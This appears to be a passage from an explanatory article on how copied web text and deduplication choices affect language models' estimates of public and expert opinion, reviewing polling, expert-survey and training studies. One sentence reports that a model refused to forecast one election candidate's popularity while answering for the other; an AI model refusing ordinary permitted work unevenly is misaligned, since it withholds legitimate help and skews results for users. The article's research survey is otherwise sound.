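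Liu and colleagues found the same contrast between methods in three open models. They measured spread by entropy, which is higher when answers are more evenly divided. Average entropy was 0.77 for human answers to the World Values Survey, 0.83 to 0.87 for the percentages the models stated, and 0.17 to 0.51 for the models' answer probabilities. On 37 percent of questions, the answer a model rated most popular was not the one it would have given when answering for the group.

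Asking models for percentages does not always work either. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared five national polls with forecasts that nine models or model versions made almost daily during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Each forecast gave the percentage of voters who would tell an exit poll that they had a favorable opinion of a candidate.

All nine models overestimated Kamala Harris's popularity. The polls showed a nearly even split, but the median forecast was about 60 percent favorable, some 10 to 15 points too high, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo forecast well over 80 percent. Forecasts for Donald Trump were mostly off by 5 to 10 points, too high against some polls and too low against others. Web search did not consistently help. The polls covered somewhat different populations from the voters in the prompt, which could explain an error of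 a few points but hardly one of 30.

### Economists and philosophers

Surveys of experts allow similar tests, though most researchers have asked models to act as an expert and few have asked them how expert opinion is divided. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, told 15 models to answer 885 questions as an academic economist. Prominent economists had already answered the same questions for a panel run from Chicago. The models chose the economists' most common answer between 45 and 65 percent of the time.

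The table compares all the answers, leaving out economists who gave no opinion.

| Answer | Economists | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or strongly agree | 56.5% | 60.0% |
| Uncertain | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree or strongly disagree | 17.9% | 27.5% |

The models were uncertain only half as often, but they did not lean much further toward agreement. They also did worse on questions that divided the economists. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the most common answer is harder to guess when it has 40 percent of the votes than when it has 90.

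Each model answered each question once, so the study can't measure a model's estimate of the share of economists who hold an opinion. If 60 of 100 economists agree with a proposal, a model that answers "agree" matches the majority whether it would estimate the share at 60 or 99 percent.

In 13 of the 15 models, answers matched those of Nobel laureates slightly better than those of other panelists, by 0.7 to 3 percentage points. Gürdal and Torul infer that the training text gives extra weight to the profession's most famous members. Frequent reprinting of laureates' opinions would have this effect. But laureates may also write more, or hold opinions that models would reach anyway, and nobody counted the pages that carry their opinions.

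Philosophers' opinions are better suited to measuring disagreement, because many philosophers have published their positions on a standard list of questions. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, seven models simulated 277 real philosophers, and the models' answers varied less than the philosophers' own. The models tended to give specialists in the same field similar views. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) simulated physicists and philosophers of science and found only modest differences between the simulated and human respondents in average agreement with statements about scientific realism, the view that successful theories describe the world as it is. But the simulated scores clustered around the middle while the human scores were spread almost evenly, a difference that comparing only the averages would have missed.

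Models do not always agree too much. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), different models playing the same computer security experts rarely gave similar answers, and their answers resembled those of the real experts just as little.

### Confidence among climate scientists and biologists

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many statements in its reports with low, medium, high or very high confidence, depending on the evidence and how far experts agree. *ClimateX* (2023) hid these labels and asked models to guess them. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) repeated the test with newer models on 300 statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed 48.7 percent of the labels correctly, compared with 39.7 percent for the much older GPT-3.5 and 36.2 percent for three educated people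 who were not climate experts.

Most models overstated the experts' confidence, mainly on statements with low or medium labels. That pattern alone is weak evidence of a bias, because a wrong guess can only be too high when the label is "low" and too low when it is "very high". The average error over all statements is more informative. With the four levels scored from 0 to 3, Llama 3 70B guessed 0.44 of a level too high on average, but Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.07.

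With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 89.3 percent right. The IPCC reports are public and print the label after each statement, so much of this gain may come from looking up the answer. The result still shows that a model can correct a poor estimate of expert opinion by consulting a document where the experts state their view.

A model that finds only a few papers can make the opposite mistake and reject a claim that experts accept. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, collected claims that expert-run databases accept or reject. For 406 claims about interactions between molecules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the experts 60 percent of the time when given one abstract chosen by experts, but only 52 percent when given five from a search. It often treated a lack of clear support as refutation. Few papers discuss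 such claims, so too little text is a more likely problem here than too much copying.

### Rival explanations

Copying is one of several ways in which opinion in text can come to differ from opinion in a population. Another is that some people write more than others. The earlier formula can include this:

odds among pages = odds among people × ratio of writing rates × ratio of copying rates.

If only half of the 60 experts who hold A write anything, while all 40 who hold B do, the original texts favor B by 40 to 30. If each A statement appears on ten pages and each B statement on two, A still gets 300 of 380 pages, or 79 percent. Someone who saw only the pages could not tell how much of the distortion came from experts not writing and how much came from uneven copying.

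Dissenters can also account for a larger share of the text than of the profession, because people write more about disputed questions than settled ones. This can happen without any copying if each dissenter writes more often than their colleagues.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) shows that a model can mistake what others say for what they believe. Groups of model-driven agents discussed a policy that 80 percent of them had been instructed to oppose privately. Many went along with it in public. When the researchers privately asked the dissenters how much of the group opposed the policy, agents running on GPT-4o estimated 49 percent on average. This misjudgment came from statements in a prompt, so it doesn't show that training has the same effect.

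None of these features of text can explain the contrast between played and stated opinions. Gong and colleagues used one model, trained on one body of text, and found greatly exaggerated agreement with one method of asking and slightly too little with the other. The method of asking must therefore cause most of the exaggeration.

Li and colleagues attribute it to a habit of giving the most likely answer. Suppose a model has to guess a stranger's opinion, and 60 percent of the population holds opinion A while 40 percent holds opinion B. If the model always guesses A, it is right 60 percent of the time. If it guesses A 60 percent of the time and B the rest, it is right only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model rewarded for correct guesses should therefore always name the majority opinion, even if it knows the exact split.

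The arithmetic is right, but next-word training rewards a model for matching the shares in the text, not for giving correct single answers. Later fine-tuning could reward those. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, also suspect fine-tuning. They asked 35 models whether they agreed with 4,407 everyday statements and whether most people would, and many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1. Their 2,046 human participants were much more divided. For example, only 12 of 21 agreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up".

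Fine-tuning could also affect stated percentages. Claude 3 Haiku refused to forecast Harris's popularity but not Trump's, so developers' precautions about elections did not apply equally to the two candidates. Parikh and colleagues mention such precautions and a lack of varied text about Harris as possible causes of the errors, but they tested neither. Harris had become the candidate only that summer, while journalists had covered Trump for a decade.

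Fine-tuning and the tendency to give the most likely answer best explain the near-unanimous subgroups. They don't easily explain why a model that states percentages would favor Harris, unless fine-tuning also taught it a political preference. The content of the training text is a serious possible explanation for that error, but unbalanced copying is only one way the text could be unrepresentative.

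### How to isolate copying

No published study appears to show that copying caused a model's error about what experts or the public believe. Nguyen and colleagues assume that models accept a statement more readily the more often people endorse it in the training data, but did not examine that data. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) comes closer. It used models to identify which explanations of high-temperature superconductivity physicists' papers support, and the balance among explanations shifted when the analysis accounted for how papers cite one another. So the apparent consensus in a field can depend on how often others repeat a paper's conclusions. But the researchers changed the weighting in their own analysis and did not train a model on more or fewer copies.

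A first study could use an open model whose training text is public, such as Olmo 3. Researchers would choose several hundred survey questions, find the pages that take each side, and group pages copied from the same original. For each side of each question, they would then calculate the number of original texts per believer and the number of pages per original text. If copying misleads the model, its errors should grow with the number of pages per original among questions with similar numbers of originals per believer. The researchers would also have to check the corpus for the survey results themselves, because asking the model whether it recalls them is not enough. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models answered in every trial that they did not recall the published results of an American survey, but they could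 still have learned from the data.

Researchers running such a study could still mistake the effect of fame for the effect of copying, since websites copy well-known people, whose opinions a model may favor for other reasons. An experiment with invented experts would avoid this. Researchers could invent several hundred professions of 100 experts each, split 60 to 40 on some question, and write one statement per expert. They would then arrange the statements in the three patterns from the invented example, reword the extra pages so that deduplication would not remove them, and add unrelated text to make the corpora equally long. Every page should name its expert, so that a model could in principle count people. The researchers would train copies of the same model on these corpora.

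Before and after fine-tuning, the researchers would ask each model what percentage of the experts hold A and, separately, have it answer as one of those experts. A model that counted each expert once would say 60 percent in all three cases. If its stated share moved toward 88 percent in one case and 23 percent in another, copying would be the cause, because nothing else about the experts had changed. If the stated share stayed near 60 percent but the model nearly always chose A when answering as an expert, the problem would be in how the model answers.

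## Could changes to training correct the inflation?

Developers could correct for copying by keeping one text from each copy family, giving larger families only slightly more weight than small ones, labeling each text with its source, or training the model to discount dependent reports. Removing or reweighting copies changes how often a claim appears in the training data, while labeling puts the source next to the claim. Discounting is a skill the model has to apply when a prompt contains several reports.

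Researchers have tested these corrections at different stages of training. *Pretraining* is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict trillions of tokens. *Fine-tuning* is shorter, later training on selected examples.

| Correction | Tested in | What the tests measured | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one text per copy family | Pretraining; a news filter for a fine-tuned model | Benchmark scores; false claims accepted and learned | Loses evidence that some copies add |
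| Weight families by a slowly rising function | Pretraining | Benchmark scores | Leaves part of the inflation |
| Label texts with their source | Pretraining; fine-tuning on invented definitions | Learning speed; which source's claims a model absorbs | Needs records of where texts came from |
| Train models to discount dependent reports | Fine-tuning | Answers to prompts that contain several reports | Does not change what pretraining taught |

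The pretraining studies did not measure whether a model became better calibrated about facts or opinions. The studies that measured belief used fine-tuning or prompts.

### The 60 experts again

In the earlier example, 60 of 100 experts hold opinion A and each of their statements appears on ten pages. The other 40 hold opinion B, with two pages per statement, so A has 88 percent of the pages. Suppose a developer gives every copy family of *n* pages a total weight *w*(*n*). A's share of the training text is then

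60 *w*(10) / [60 *w*(10) + 40 *w*(2)].

Without a correction, *w*(*n*) = *n*. Keeping one page per family makes *w*(*n*) = 1. A common slowly rising weight is 1 + ln *n*, where ln is the natural logarithm. If a program tries to keep one page but misses half of the extra copies, *w*(*n*) = 1 + (*n* − 1)/2. The last column shows the results when websites copy the minority's statements ten times and the majority's twice.

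| Correction | Weight of ten pages | Weight of two pages | A's share | A's share if B is copied more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 88% | 23% |
| Keep one page per family | 1 | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Weight of 1 + ln *n* | 3.30 | 1.69 | 75% | 43% |
| Keep one page, but miss half of the extra copies | 5.5 | 1.5 | 85% | 29% |

The logarithmic weight removes nearly half of the exaggeration, but when B is copied more, the true majority still looks like a minority. A program that caught 90 percent of the extra copies would still leave A's share at 72 percent, and it would need to catch about 97 percent to bring the share within five points of the truth. Metales and colleagues' program caught 92 percent of lightly edited reprints, which would bring the share to 70 percent. If a language model had reworded the copies, the same program would leave the share at 88 percent.

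One page per expert is the right weight for estimating how many experts hold an opinion. For a question of fact, a family whose newspapers did some of their own reporting should get a weight above one. The logarithm is a poor way to set that weight because it grows without limit. It gives a family of 1,000 pages a weight of 7.9, whereas Clemen and Winkler's formula never goes above 3.3 when the errors have a correlation of 0.3. A weight that leveled off would be easier to justify, but the developer would have to estimate the correlation for each family.

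None of these weights corrects for experts who write more than their colleagues. Someone who publishes ten original columns starts ten copy families.

### Why developers put repetition back

Removing every copy conflicts with how developers build training data. The *Olmo 3* developers removed duplicates, then repeated some pages up to seven times. *Olmo 3* cites earlier findings that deduplication makes training more efficient, that having many duplicates is a weak sign of a page's quality, and that the benefit of repeating a text fades quickly after a handful of repetitions. Deduplication discards the duplicate count, so the developers used a separate program to score each page's quality.

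The repetition improved results when text was limited. The Olmo 3 developers chose 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion. They got better results by including the top 5 percent several times and filling the remaining space with single copies of other pages than by taking the best quarter once.

Their scoring program learned to judge quality from chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, with ordinary web pages as the bad examples. It therefore gives high scores to pages that resemble a helpful answer, whether or not the writer gathered any information. If all of A's statements scored in the top group and were repeated seven times, while B's appeared once, A's share would be 420 out of 460, or 91 percent. Repeating text because it scored well can exaggerate a majority as much as copying did, even after a program has found every copy.

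Other developers use the duplicate count itself to decide how often to repeat a page. They have sensible reasons, since people repost text they find useful and site owners keep good pages online for years. *K2-V2* recommends removing duplicates across the whole collection so that "repetition is a design choice, not an accident", and then repeating documents according to signals such as how many years they stayed online. The developers of TxT360, the collection behind that model, repeated a page three times if it had 2 to 5 duplicates, five times for up to 100, eight times for up to 1,000 and ten times beyond that. If those numbers refer to the size of the copy family, the rule would give A 300 pages and B 120, so A's share would be 71 percent.

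Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues argue in *FineWeb2* (2025) that this rule favors the wrong pages, because the most heavily duplicated text is generally of lower quality. Their corpus covers more than a thousand languages. In each language, they removed near-duplicates across all crawls, keeping one page from each cluster and recording the cluster's size. They later used those sizes to decide how often to repeat each surviving page, a step they call *rehydration*.

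To set the weights, they looked at how many pages their quality filters rejected at each cluster size. These filters remove pages with, for example, a lot of internal repetition or hardly any common words. Let *g* be the share of all pages that the filters rejected, *r* the share rejected at a particular cluster size, and *r*_min the lowest such share. Cluster sizes with *r* above *g* get a weight of 1, and the size with the lowest rejection rate gets 10. The rest fall in between, which with a straight line gives

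*w* = 1 + 9(*g* − *r*)/(*g* − *r*_min).

If the filters rejected 40 percent of pages overall and 25 percent at the best cluster size, pages from a cluster size with a 31 percent rejection rate would get a weight of 6.4. In most languages the researchers checked, the rejection rate was high for pages with no duplicates, lower for moderately duplicated pages, and high again for the most duplicated ones.

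Penedo and colleagues tested each step by training separate 1.46-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens in each of nine languages. Deduplication generally improved benchmark scores, though by very different amounts across languages. Rehydration generally improved them further, even in languages where deduplication had made little difference. The complete FineWeb2 dataset produced better models than earlier multilingual collections in 11 of 14 languages, but that result reflects its language identification and filtering as well as its handling of repetition.

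This is evidence from pretraining that some repetition is useful. But the tests covered reading comprehension, general knowledge, language understanding and common sense, and Penedo and colleagues note that they did not measure bias or diversity. A model could improve on all of these tests while getting worse at estimating how experts are divided.

With the 60 experts, the rule could also put A's share anywhere from 13 to 94 percent. If families of two and ten pages had the same rejection rate, they would get the same weight and A's share would be 60 percent. The share would reach 13 or 94 percent if one size got a weight of 10 and the other a weight of 1. Sizes as close as two and ten would probably get more similar weights, but nothing in the rule ensures this.

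Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in the *xGen-small Technical Report* that most current methods, whether they stop deduplication early or repeat pages afterward, give duplicates a weight that rises more slowly than their number, often roughly as a logarithm. The 75 percent in the table is therefore closer to current practice than the 60 or the 88. Nijkamp and colleagues also found that documents that appear more often tend to be better, but they acknowledge that published evidence for this is limited.

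They propose recording the counts and deciding how to use them later, when choosing the training text. For each document, they store how often it occurred, in how many crawls, and on how many web domains. A developer with these records could ignore repeated visits to one page and still take account of reposting. A count of domains, like a count of outlets, does not show how many sources there were, but the records would make it inexpensive to train several small models, each with the documents weighted differently, and compare their estimates of opinion.

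Nijkamp and colleagues also keep several versions from each cluster of near-duplicates, so a page chosen for repetition can appear in varied wording. This may help a model learn language, but Slocum and colleagues' experiments suggest it could also make a copied claim more influential.

### A filter for incoming news

A developer who updates a model from the news could remove copies before deciding which claims to teach it. Metales and colleagues simulated such a system. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned from a 30-day stream of reports containing 400 true facts about invented people, 100 genuine updates to well-known facts and 171 lies. Each lie had one original report and ten copies. A second model had to judge a claim true before the first could train on it.

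The judge saw either all the reports received so far, up to ten, or only the earliest report from each copy family that a program had detected. The program's error rates came from the earlier measurements on real news.

| Judge | Copied lies accepted, all reports | Copied lies accepted, one per family | Truths accepted, all reports | Truths accepted, one per family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
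| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

Showing one report per family cut the share of copied lies accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. The largest drop in the share of true claims accepted was 4.2 points, for Llama 3.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved least because it usually accepts a claim after a single report. Llama 3.2 rejected about three quarters of the true claims whichever way the reports were presented.

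With phi4 as judge, giving the judge better evidence cut the share of lies about invented people that the learner absorbed from 83 to 51 percent. Training on fewer copies had little effect by itself. Without a judge, the learner absorbed 86 percent of these lies when it trained on every report and 83 percent when it trained on each claim once, a difference that could be due to chance. The learner regularly rehearsed claims it had accepted, so even a claim that arrived once was repeated in training. The stream also contained no competing reports about the invented people. Removing copies might matter more in pretraining, where other text can dilute or contradict a claim.

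Simple counting rules did badly. Requiring three reports let in every copied lie but only a quarter of the truths. Requiring two copy families still let in 57 percent of the copied lies, because a lie appeared to have a second source if the program missed just one of its ten copies. If the program catches each copy with probability 0.92, it misses at least one with probability 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 0.57. The same rule also rejected the half of the truths that had only one source.

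The filter failed against two other kinds of lie. When the copies were reworded, the program linked none of them, and phi4 accepted 67 percent of the lies with or without the filter. When two outlets agreed on a lie without copying each other, there were no copies to remove, and phi4 accepted 60 percent either way. Catching such outlets would require other evidence, such as who owns them.

Metales and colleagues then inserted the claims into 15,084 real news articles and added their test for new names and other entities. With one report per family, phi4 accepted 9 percent of the copied lies instead of 57 percent, and 14 percent of the reworded lies instead of 67 percent. When the rewriting model had invented extra details, phi4 still accepted 34 percent. The share of true claims accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and by 10 points for Llama 3.2, which had partly relied on repetition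 to accept true claims too. The models accepted agreed lies as often as before.

The result for copied lies is too favorable because the researchers used articles that the same program had already identified as copies. The result for reworded lies does not have this problem, but a language model did the rewording. The entity test misses most articles that journalists base on a shared source.

A more aggressive program would catch more copies but also mistake more independent reports for copies. In the simulation, raising the rate of such mistakes from 5 to 30 percent reduced phi4's acceptance of true claims from 49 to 42 percent. A developer could have people check the doubtful cases among a few thousand news claims given to a model, but not among billions of pretraining pages.

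### Telling the model where a text came from

A developer can add the information a reader would use to recognize copies, instead of removing them. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models pretrained with each page's web address placed before its text. They learned more from the same amount of text, with almost no extra computation. Adding a real or invented address to a prompt could also steer their answers, so the models had learned to associate addresses with kinds of content.

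*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with URLs on 60 billion tokens did as well on benchmarks as one trained without them on 100 billion. Labels for a page's quality, topic or format did not noticeably speed up training. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages whose hidden structure the researchers knew, and found that training with labels made models worse at inferring that structure from a short passage. A model trained only on text with source labels might similarly fail to recognize an agency story from its wording when the label is missing.

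These are pretraining results, but none of them concerns copied claims. A web address identifies only the publisher, so a developer would need to label each copy family, for example with a number shared by the agency story and all its reprints.

Even a perfect family label would not make the model discount copies. Next-word training would teach it what each family's articles say, but a user who asks about the fire supplies no label. The model could then average over pages, which gives the boiler room 91 percent as before, or over families, which gives 25 percent. Training on the labeled articles does not reward averaging over families more than averaging over pages.

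A model can learn to treat labels differently when other training text shows which labels mark reliable text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed this in a 2.8-billion-parameter model in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned the model in two stages.

In the first stage, the model saw definitions such as "*tag* xyz Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about xyz. The tag was one of two random strings. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other always conflicted with them. In the second stage, the model saw only new definitions, with new aliases and no answers. When asked about the new aliases, it made more use of the definitions that carried the reliable tag. The training text never stated which tag was reliable, so the model had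 learned this from the first stage, where it saw the definitions alongside the answers.

The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It grew with the size of the model and with how reliably the tag indicated a correct definition. It also depended on word order and disappeared in most versions where the person's name did not come last. For reasons that remain unexplained, the model did better on direct questions about who an alias referred to when the definition had a completely new tag than when it had the reliable one.

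Models might learn something similar about real sources from pretraining text, since an encyclopedia article helps predict other pages better than an anonymous forum post does. A label such as "reprint" could work the same way, because it would recur often enough for a model to learn its value. But a reprint is no more likely to be false than the original. A model that learned to distrust text labeled as a reprint would reject true stories, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when given a note that three reports had one source. The model should learn that a reprint adds nothing if it already has the original. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test whether a model can learn this from a tag.

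### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues trained a model to be less influenced by repeated text. They first gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event, with each table attributed to an invented source. The models generally trusted government agencies most, then newspapers, and private individuals and social media users least.

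Repetition reversed this order. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice and a government agency's table once, every model favored the social media user. The repeat shifted the models' average preference by 30 percentage points. Attributing the two copies to different social media users increased the shift only to 34 points, and putting both users' names above a single table produced a shift of just 6 points. So the models were responding mainly to repeated text and much less to how many people supported the claim. Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect but often did not restore the original order.

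To correct this, Schuster and colleagues used two copies of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. One copy stayed fixed and answered prompts without repetition. They fine-tuned the other to give the same probabilities when one of the tables appeared twice. The training also penalized changes to its answers on unrepeated prompts. The sources in training were newspapers and private individuals, and the model was then tested on two kinds of source it had not seen in training, government agencies and social media users.

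Together with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2 percent, from 45.9 points to 9.6, when an agency's table competed with one that had no source. The model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the agency. When the agency competed with a social media user, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3 percent.

These results show that fine-tuning can make a model respond less to copies in a prompt. But the training examples only repeated an existing table, so they did not reward giving extra weight to a genuine second source. A model could score well by ignoring all agreement. Schuster and colleagues also caution that it would be inappropriate to remove repeated text from a real document collection without considering its source, and that their method might not carry over to more realistic conflicts.

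### Training a model to recognize new evidence

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained models both to ignore copies and to respond to new evidence. Their prompts described invented cases, such as one about whether a valve was open. Each prompt specified the prior probability, every source's record of correct and incorrect measurements, and whether each report contained a new measurement or passed on an earlier one.

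How much a report should change the odds that a claim is true depends on the source's track record and whether the report adds a new measurement. If a source has been right seven times and wrong once, and nothing else is known about its reliability, the chance that its next measurement is right is (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.8. Its report therefore multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Further reports that repeat the same measurement leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. A new measurement that agrees, from a different source that has been right five times and wrong three times, multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, regardless of how often others repeated the first measurement.

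The researchers wrote 14 versions of each case, which differed in the copies and new measurements they contained. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the model the correct probability for seven versions. The new method added penalties for three kinds of mistake:

- changing the answer when a report adds no evidence,
- changing it by the wrong amount when a report does add evidence,
- changing it when the same reports appear in a different order.

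They fine-tuned two models with about 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on 4,000 cases. The table compares errors on new cases after the two kinds of training. Errors are in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Measure | Qwen3-4B, ordinary | Qwen3-4B, new method | Phi-4-mini, ordinary | Phi-4-mini, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the answer after eight rounds of copying (should be 0) | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
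| Typical error in responding to new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

A change of 1.01 in log-odds moves a probability from 50 to 73 percent, while a change of 0.09 moves it only to 52 percent. The new method cut the effect of copying by 89 to 91 percent and the error in responding to new evidence by 41 to 44 percent.

Huang and colleagues also checked that the models had not simply stopped changing their answers. They compared pairs of prompts in which the last report had the same author and the same result, but one prompt called it a copy and the other called it a new measurement. After ordinary training, the difference between a model's answers was 3 to 7 percent of what it should have been. After the new training, it was 77 to 78 percent. This is better evidence that the models count sources than a weaker response to repetition would be on its own.

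The comparison gives the new method an advantage, however, because none of the seven versions used in ordinary training contained a copied report. Some of the improvement may come simply from training on labeled copies, which a developer could do without the extra penalties. The new method was also slightly less accurate on cases with unfamiliar prior probabilities and track records.

Fine-tuning in both studies changed how the models used reports in a prompt but did not correct what they had learned in pretraining. A model could therefore count three reprints in a prompt as one source and still repeat a copied error from memory. Huang and colleagues' models were also told correctly which report came from which. On the web, a program would have to infer this, and if it mistook an independent report for a copy, a model trained to discount copies would ignore good evidence.

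Developers could check the combined effect of such a program and such a model without knowing the exact probability that each claim is true. Shao and colleagues recommend comparing *Brier scores*, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Some of this error is unavoidable, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70 percent will be wrong 30 percent of the time. If the questions and evidence stay the same, a correction doesn't change that part, so the change in score estimates how much closer the answers have come to the right probabilities. A few hundred news claims that investigators later settled, with the original reports and their copies, would be enough for a first test.
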